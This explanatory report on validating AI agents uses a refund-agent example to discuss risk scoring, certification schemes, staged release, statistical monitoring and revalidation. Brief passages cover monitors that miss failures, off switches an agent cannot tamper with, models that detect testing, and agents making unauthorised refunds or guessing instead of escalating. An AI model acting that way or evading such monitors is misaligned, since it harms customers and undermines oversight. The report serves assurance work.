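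Two features of VITAL's scoring would be useful to the shop. The base risk depends on what the agent could reach if its controls failed, not only on what its instructions allow. If the refund agent's password would also let it issue gift cards, that possibility counts toward the base risk. VITAL also sets minimum ratings that override the score. A simple retrieval tool used in direct patient care would score only 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, a low rating, but the minimum for that use raises its rating to very high.

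VITAL requires ten kinds of evidence, including a description of the intended use, a list of who is accountable for what, a test plan with pass marks set in advance, the test results, and logs that allow a reviewer to reconstruct a run. The company also has to list its outside suppliers and plan how to monitor the agent. If the company uses evidence from someone else's tests, the configuration, data, tool permissions and pass marks in those tests have to match its own closely enough.

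Human review counts as a control that the company has to test, and it doesn't lower the initial risk score. Burugupalli and colleagues consider review effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Review by a clerk who sees only "Refund $80?" and an approve button would not meet this standard.

So far, the team has applied VITAL to the two AstraZeneca agents and two illustrative ones. This produced risk ratings, lists of required tests and examples of failures that a plausible answer could hide, but it didn't measure how many failures VITAL catches. The team acknowledges that it hasn't yet established how well VITAL works as a validation method. It plans a 12-to-18-month study of three to five agents, which may measure how often independent assessors agree on a rating and what share of known failure types they detect.

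Assessors may disagree on ratings, because the multipliers are illustrative and the ratings depend on them. When the team made the multipliers less spread out, three of the four agents dropped by one category. The refund agent would also be borderline. If we replace patient impact with financial impact, as the team suggests for other fields, and set it to 1, the agent scores 8.75 (moderate) if it carries out approved actions (A = 7) and its payments are partly reversible (1.25). But an assessor who thinks the agent plans its own steps would choose A = 8 and get 10 (high).

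### The principle of validated deployment

Around an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle, validated deployment, is that an agent's tests and release criteria should match its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of the field it works in. There should also be criteria for updating and withdrawing the agent.

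Under this principle, the agent's developer builds test environments and grading methods that assess what the agent does, not just what its model can do. The company that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it. Outside evaluators independently check whether the agent meets these criteria, using realistic environments that change as the agent acts.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify a failure rate, number of test runs or confidence level, so the shop could follow it with 100 runs or 100,000. The supporting examples are separate company practices, such as Amazon's proposal to reduce an agent's autonomy automatically after a security alert. They don't include a trial of whether companies that follow the principle release safer agents.

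### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even a good assurance case leaves some risk, and someone has to decide to accept it. Under VITAL, the company running the clinical trials remains accountable for that decision, even if other companies supply the model and software. The company's quality and governance staff approve the remaining risk and the rules for retesting.

At the shop, a manager who answers for refund losses and customer complaints should make the decision, not the developers who want to see their work in use. The manager should sign a short statement that names the version, the permissions, the doubts and the expiry date. A manager who reads only "all tests passed" in the case can't know that the margin on unauthorised refunds is 5%.

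Another reason to treat disclosures as a hard limit is that the shop can't accept a loss of privacy on a customer's behalf the way it can accept a loss of its own money.

### Certificates for organisations and for agents

A company that buys an agent may also ask for a certificate, but certifying an organisation's processes is different from certifying a system's behaviour. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited bodies certify this management system, not how an agent behaves. A company could require 50 test runs before each release and complete them every time. That would be good evidence of discipline, but 50 runs without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate.

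| Scheme or guidance | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited bodies issue certificates |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The system and its developer's processes | Rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | How organisations manage risk | Guidance, with no certificate |
| Singapore's framework for agents | How organisations limit, test and monitor agents | Guidance, with no certificate |
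| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | Private certificates, with tests every three months |

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs, allow people to interrupt them or override their output, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. For most of the listed uses, developers will be able to assess their own systems.

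The EU postponed the rules for listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have so far published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Conforming to a harmonised standard gives a legal presumption of meeting the corresponding requirements, so for now that presumption is available only for quality management, which is an organisational process.

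An agent that refunds headphones probably isn't high-risk. But letting it also decide which customers may pay in instalments could count as assessing their credit. A duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since August 2026. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the postponement did not delay this duty.

NIST issues guidance but doesn't certify agents. Its AI risk framework calls for minimum performance levels and an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system. NIST also plans further guidance on security controls for AI systems, which will cover the risks of several agents working together. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked for comments on how to secure agents. In their reply, the Princeton University researchers estimated that agents running critical infrastructure on their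 own would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no agent in March 2026 came close. They recommend following aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. None of the schemes in the table appears to require this for agents.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published a governance framework specifically for agents, in which it asks companies to check after release that an agent still works as expected. A case study that applies the framework recommends running the off switch in a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. An engineer can test the switch by giving the agent a long task, pressing the switch and checking that no further tool calls run.

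### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 covers both the organisation and the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls on matters such as security, reliability and data privacy.

BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of a company's governance, policies and operational controls alongside adversarial tests of the agent. According to Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, an auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or accesses restricted information. The full audit is annual, according to Zeltser.

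The scheme is gaining support. In October 2026, the American accountants' institute AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). BlackLine says that in November it became the first platform for financial operations with AI agents to hold an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

An AIUC-1 certificate could be useful evidence for part of the shop's assurance case. Adversarial prompts are a form of debug testing, so they can support a sub-claim that known attacks don't work, but not the claim that at most 2% of ordinary requests fail.

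### Whether independent assessors help

Developers who have spent a year on an agent want to release it and may not notice assumptions they have made from the start. An outsider is more likely to question those assumptions, for example by asking whether the payment service ever replies late.

How much an outside assessor finds depends on the scope of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's work from those that apply independent methods. An assessor who only checks the shop's calculations would find that 1 failure in 5,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.095% on the failure rate. The assessor would discover the problem with late payments only by questioning the test environment or injecting faults independently.

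Critics worry that certificates create false confidence. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. A vendor could get a version certified that only answers questions, then sell another that also makes payments. Some controls on safety and social harm also rest on judgement, and vendors can meet them with documents alone. Buyers can guard against this by checking that the certificate names the model version and tools they will use, and by asking for the latest quarterly test results.

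This is mainly a problem of scope and access. A narrow certificate isn't misleading if buyers can see how narrow it is, and an assessor with access to the code, the logs and a working copy of the agent can test much more than one who only reads policies. But resolving some doubts may require access to the model's internals, as Apollo Research has argued for models that recognise when they are being tested, and neither the shop nor its auditor would have that access.

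Incentives are harder to fix, because the vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

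AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This is reasonable, but the strength of the incentive depends on the amounts involved. As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $100,000 from a client, and passing a doubtful agent raises the chance of a $2 million claim by two percentage points. The expected extra loss is $40,000, so AIUC still makes money by being lenient. With a $10 million claim, the expected extra loss would be $200,000, and AIUC would do better to be strict. The calculation leaves out AIUC's reputation, which also gives it a reason to be careful. But insurance gives AIUC no incentive to prevent harm that the policy doesn't cover. AICPA's involvement could add some outside authority, though AIUC remains a partner in the joint certification.

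A certificate also doesn't necessarily transfer liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the shop should assume it will have to answer for its agent's promises even if an auditor approved the agent. Making assessors liable for careless certificates would give them a stronger reason to look for problems. They might respond by certifying less and adding more exclusions, which would at least make the certificate's limits clearer.

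For a refund agent with a $100 cap, an engineer from another team who has access to everything may be a better assessor than an outside firm that sees only documents. The engineer should have the authority to delay the release and shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on the release. The case for an outside assessor is stronger when failures would mainly hurt people outside the company, as with agents that handle medical data or loans, because the company has less reason of its own to find those failures.

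## Monitoring in operation and revalidating after changes

Even after the engineer approves release 1.0, some doubts will remain until the agent serves real customers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same problem for cars. Only deployment at scale can resolve the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty makes it hard to justify deploying. A common answer is to release in stages, so that early mistakes affect few people.

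### Releasing in stages

The shop's plan could have four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | New evidence | The shop goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nothing, because clerks handle every request | Decisions on current requests | Over 2% of its decisions would have been wrong |
| 5% of customers, with approval | Talk to customers and propose refunds | Customers' replies to its questions | Clerks rightly reject over 2% of its proposals |
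| 5% of customers, alone | Pay up to $100 | Real retries, late payments and repeat claims | It discloses anyone's data, or unauthorised refunds trigger an alarm |
| 30%, then all customers | The same | Rare failures and heavy traffic | The same |

The shop should choose a random 5% of customers rather than 5% of requests, so that someone who returns the next day gets the same system. Clerks serve everyone else at the same time, so if a big sale brings in odd requests, both groups get them and the comparison stays fair.

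At 500 requests a month, even an agent that made unauthorised refunds on 1% of requests, ten times the 0.1% limit, would make about five a month and cost at most $500. But evidence accumulates slowly at this volume. A month without an unauthorised refund supports a limit of only 0.6%, and collecting the 2,995 clean requests needed to support the 0.1% limit would take six months.

The size of each stage can depend on the record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage to a conservative bound on the chance of completing it without a failure. The simpler formula t₀/(t₀ + t) illustrates the idea. If the shop wants an 80% chance of no data disclosure in the next stage, that stage can have at most a quarter as many requests as the agent has already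 handled without a disclosure. After 5,000 clean test runs, the first stage can have 1,250 requests and the next 1,562. The agent would need about ten clean stages before the shop could give it a month's 10,000 requests in one stage.

Utah is using staged release for a higher-stakes agent from the company Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fortune (2026) instead describes the first step as 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of later interactions.

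Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. A disagreement also isn't always the agent's mistake. Even 250 renewals without an error would only support an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, which seems high for drugs that can do serious harm. The condition for moving to the next stage should therefore specify a required result as well as a number of cases.

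The shop also needs enough clerks to take over if it goes back a stage, and a way to hand them conversations already under way. Switching the agent off doesn't recover money it has already paid.

### What to record and watch

For each request, the shop should record the version of every component, the tool calls and their replies, and the final state of the order and payment. It should check the payment again a few days later, in case the bank has rejected the transfer.

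Rule violations are worth counting even when a runtime contract blocks them. A rise in blocked payments from five a month to 50 means that something has changed, although no money has been lost. A rise in escalations may mean that a tool has broken, and a fall may mean that the agent has started to guess instead of escalating. A jump in cost or latency can also be a sign of a broken tool, because agents often keep retrying it.

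Complaints and error logs aren't enough, because many failures are silent. Panellists in a webinar covered by InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) also raised this problem. The table shows an invented month in which the agent fails 200 of 10,000 requests.

| Failure | Cases | In the error log | Customer complains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that wasn't due | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of a refund that was due | 100 | 0 | 30 |
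| Unnecessary handover | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Refund announced but never paid | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 10 | 55 |

The shop would hear of at most 65 of the 200 failures. If refunds that weren't due rose from 10 to 100, neither count would change, because customers are unlikely to report a refund made in their favor.

People therefore need to review a random sample of all requests, including those that seem to have gone well. Reviewing 500 a month takes about 33 hours at four minutes each. Sixteen failures in a month's sample is a reasonable trigger for an investigation, because an agent exactly at the 2% limit would reach that number in about 5% of months, while an agent that fails 4% of requests would reach it in about 85%.

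The sample is too small to check the 0.1% limit on unauthorised refunds, because at that rate it would contain only one every two months. A program should check every payment against the order and the policy, and a clerk should review the payments it flags.

Automatic monitors also miss some failures. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a language model judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the agent's context was corrupted. A statistical monitor of the agent's activity caught every case of corrupted context but did badly on goal drift. Using both makes sense if the operator can afford it.

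### Three failures in 1,000 requests

Suppose the payment checks find three unauthorised refunds in 1,000 requests. The observed rate is 0.3%, three times the limit, but that could be due to chance.

| Unauthorised refunds in 1,000 requests | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 95% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
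| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 18% |

An agent exactly at the limit would make three or more unauthorised refunds about 8% of the time, so three is a reason to look closely but not strong evidence that the guarantee has failed. Four or more would happen only about 2% of the time. However, a shop that acts only on four or more would miss a tripled failure rate in about two out of three checks. Someone should read every unauthorised refund anyway, because a single case can reveal a fault that a program can fix.

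### Why repeated looking needs a different test

The 2% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check. The shop handles ten batches of 1,000 requests a month. If it applies the rule to each batch, an agent exactly at the limit has a 17% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a month, and a 44% chance over the 90 days of the guarantee. Checking the latest 1,000 requests every day would raise these chances further.

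Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied an ordinary significance test at the 5% level to simulated streams of 1,200 scored answers, repeating it after every new observation. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On a second dataset, the rate was 67%. Li calls this test the usual industry practice.

A sequential test allows for repeated looking. For the 0.1% limit, the shop could use one that is sensitive to a tripled rate.

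1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each request without an unauthorised refund multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
3. Each unauthorised refund multiplies it by 0.003/0.001, or 3.
4. The shop raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each factor is the probability of the outcome at a failure rate of 0.3% divided by its probability at 0.1%. If the true rate is at most 0.1%, the expected score never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop checks it. This guarantee requires each request's chance of failure to stay at or below 0.1% whatever happened before, so a fault that affects many requests in a row can trigger the alarm even if the long-run average is acceptable.

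Four failures in 1,000 requests leave the score at about 11, and a fifth failure raises it to 33. The score also depends on timing, so three failures in the first 100 requests are enough to bring it to 22. The alarm takes roughly a week to go off if the failure rate is 0.3% from the start, and little more than a day if it is 1%.

This test is slow to detect a higher rate after a long good record. After 5,000 requests without an unauthorised refund, the score is about 0.00004, and the test would then take about a month to detect a tripled rate. The shop could start a new test each week and keep the earlier ones running. If it raises the threshold to 260, the 13 tests in 90 days together have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the shop would usually detect a tripled rate in two to three weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in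 general as this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

Human labels are expensive, but supplementing them with a model's predictions can reduce how many are needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined the two to monitor a small question-answering model during an experiment in which the questions became harder partway through. The combination raised an alarm significantly sooner than human labels alone, and the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

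### When the judge changes

If a language model judges the agent's work, a falling score may reflect a change in the judge rather than the agent. A judge that becomes more lenient can hide a real decline, because people are unlikely to investigate a rising score.

Li solves this with a fixed set of 200 items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them after every five new items. The agent cannot affect the judge's scores on this set, so if they move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

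Li tried this with a real switch from one Gemini model to a slightly more lenient one. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 items. With only 50 fixed items, rescored less often, it detected the switch in 7% of runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the answers look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. The experiments used written answers, not agent trajectories, so the shop would have to find out how many refund cases it needs.

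### What can void the guarantee

Some of the changes that can end the guarantee happen without any decision by the shop.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence the shop can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All failure rates, and the settings of the monitors | The enforced payment cap |
| New instructions or refund policy | Failure rates, and perhaps the answer key | The cap and the operational profile |
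| New or changed tool | Fault tests, latency and possibly all failure rates | The cap, if the agent has no new route to the money |
| New data, such as a reorganised order database | Results that depend on look-ups | Tests of the payment service |
| Accumulated memory | Results from runs with an empty memory | Limits outside the agent's control |
| Different users | The overall failure rate | The failure rate for each kind of request |

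A changed tool can affect requests that never use it, because the tool's description may be part of the model's input for every request. The shop should therefore treat a new description like new instructions. To check the effect of memory, it can run the test requests with a copy of the agent's production memory. It can also ask the vendor for a fixed model version and run the same 50 test requests every morning to detect large unannounced changes.

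A change in what users request can also break the guarantee. In the shop's earlier test, the agent failed 20% of repeat claims but only 1% of ordinary refunds. If repeat claims grow from 1% to 5% of requests and replace ordinary refunds, the overall failure rate rises from 1.55% to 1.55% + 0.04 × (20% − 1%) = 2.31%, which is over the limit. The shop can calculate this from the old results, provided the repeat claims are of the same kind as before.

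A monitor can also stop working reliably when the model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports on a failure detector calibrated on one small open-weight model and used on another. The detector ranked a failed run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the ranking accuracy to 88.5%. Operators who update the model without recalibrating the monitor may therefore lose the guarantee and be unable to tell.

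### How much old evidence is worth

Companies tend to either keep all their old evidence after a change or discard all of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much to keep between those two extremes. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer.

The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The second belief is based on summer having a smaller share of difficult scenarios (9%, against 14% in winter). Conservative Bayesian inference then gives a worst-case confidence that the failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000.

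After 200 clean summer scenarios, this confidence is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise it about as much as 120 new summer scenarios would. Extra winter driving helps less and less, because it can't settle whether summer is no worse than winter.

How much the old runs count depends on the stated beliefs, so the shop can't simply divide their number by eight. The method also assumes the car itself doesn't change and leaves software updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this kind of inference to new versions, but the assessor must have some justified belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Such a belief is hard to justify for a new language model, which can be better on average but worse on many individual tasks.

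Repeating the whole acceptance test is probably easier for the shop than arguing over whether the old one still applies. The shop can reuse the test requests, the environment and, if the policy hasn't changed, the answer key. At 25 cents a run, another 5,000 runs cost $1,250.

### Testing every change at Meta

Some companies change their agents too often to run a full test after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used the first 287 of 574 runs, collected over 52 days, to design shorter tests and the other 287 to check how closely those tests matched the full score.

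| Method, with about 200 questions | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reuse old results for stable questions | 4.62 |
| Random questions | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.03 |

The adaptive methods choose each question according to the results so far. The best one predicts the probability of passing a question as

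P(pass) = σ(α · θ − β)

Here θ is a list of the agent's estimated abilities, α measures how much the question depends on each of them, β is its difficulty, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The method repeatedly runs the question that would reveal most about θ, then uses predicted probabilities as scores for the questions it skipped. With 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run, its mean error was 1.03 points.

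Meta nevertheless deployed the fixed set. To build it, the researchers sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups and took the middle question from each. The agent can answer all 200 in parallel, while an adaptive test has to wait for results before selecting the next question. Every run also uses the same questions, so developers can see which ones a new version gets wrong. This matters because the average stays the same if 20 new failures replace 20 old ones. These advantages seem worth an extra 0.37 points of error.

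The fixed set also worked on five other families of agents, with a mean error of 1.47 points. A set built from a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of runs, perhaps because the agent was changing little at the time. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after material changes to the model, instructions or tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time.

They didn't test how often a short test misses a worse version or changes a release decision. The errors are also measured against the full benchmark, which only estimates performance in real use. The shop's errors would be smaller because its agent rarely fails. Still, if the agent failed 2% of a 519-question test, the failure rate estimated from 200 random questions would be off by about 0.6 percentage points on average. That error is small enough for catching a bad change during development, but too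 large for deciding whether an agent meets a 2% limit.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to get planned changes to a medical device's AI authorised in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

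Under FDA's 2024 edition, the plan should include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and those changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version doesn't meet them, it falls outside the plan and will probably need a new application. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

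The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose the shop compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a failure rate up to 0.2 percentage points higher. An agent that started at 1.0% could reach 2.2% after six updates, even though each one passed.

As part of its assurance case, the shop could write a similar plan for extending the refund window from 30 to 45 days. An engineer would update the policy text and the answer key, then test the agent on 1,000 random requests and another 200 from customers close to the new deadline. The shop would release the change if the agent failed at most 12 of the 1,000 requests and got every deadline right. A separate limit on unauthorised refunds would still need a longer test.

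Replacing the language model fits this procedure less well. The FDA's examples include retraining on new data of the same type and supporting new equipment, which a manufacturer can describe in advance, but a vendor's next model may differ in ways nobody can list beforehand. The shop can still fix the tests and pass marks early, so that it can't relax them after seeing the results. It should treat the new model as a new release, however, and begin again with shadow operation.
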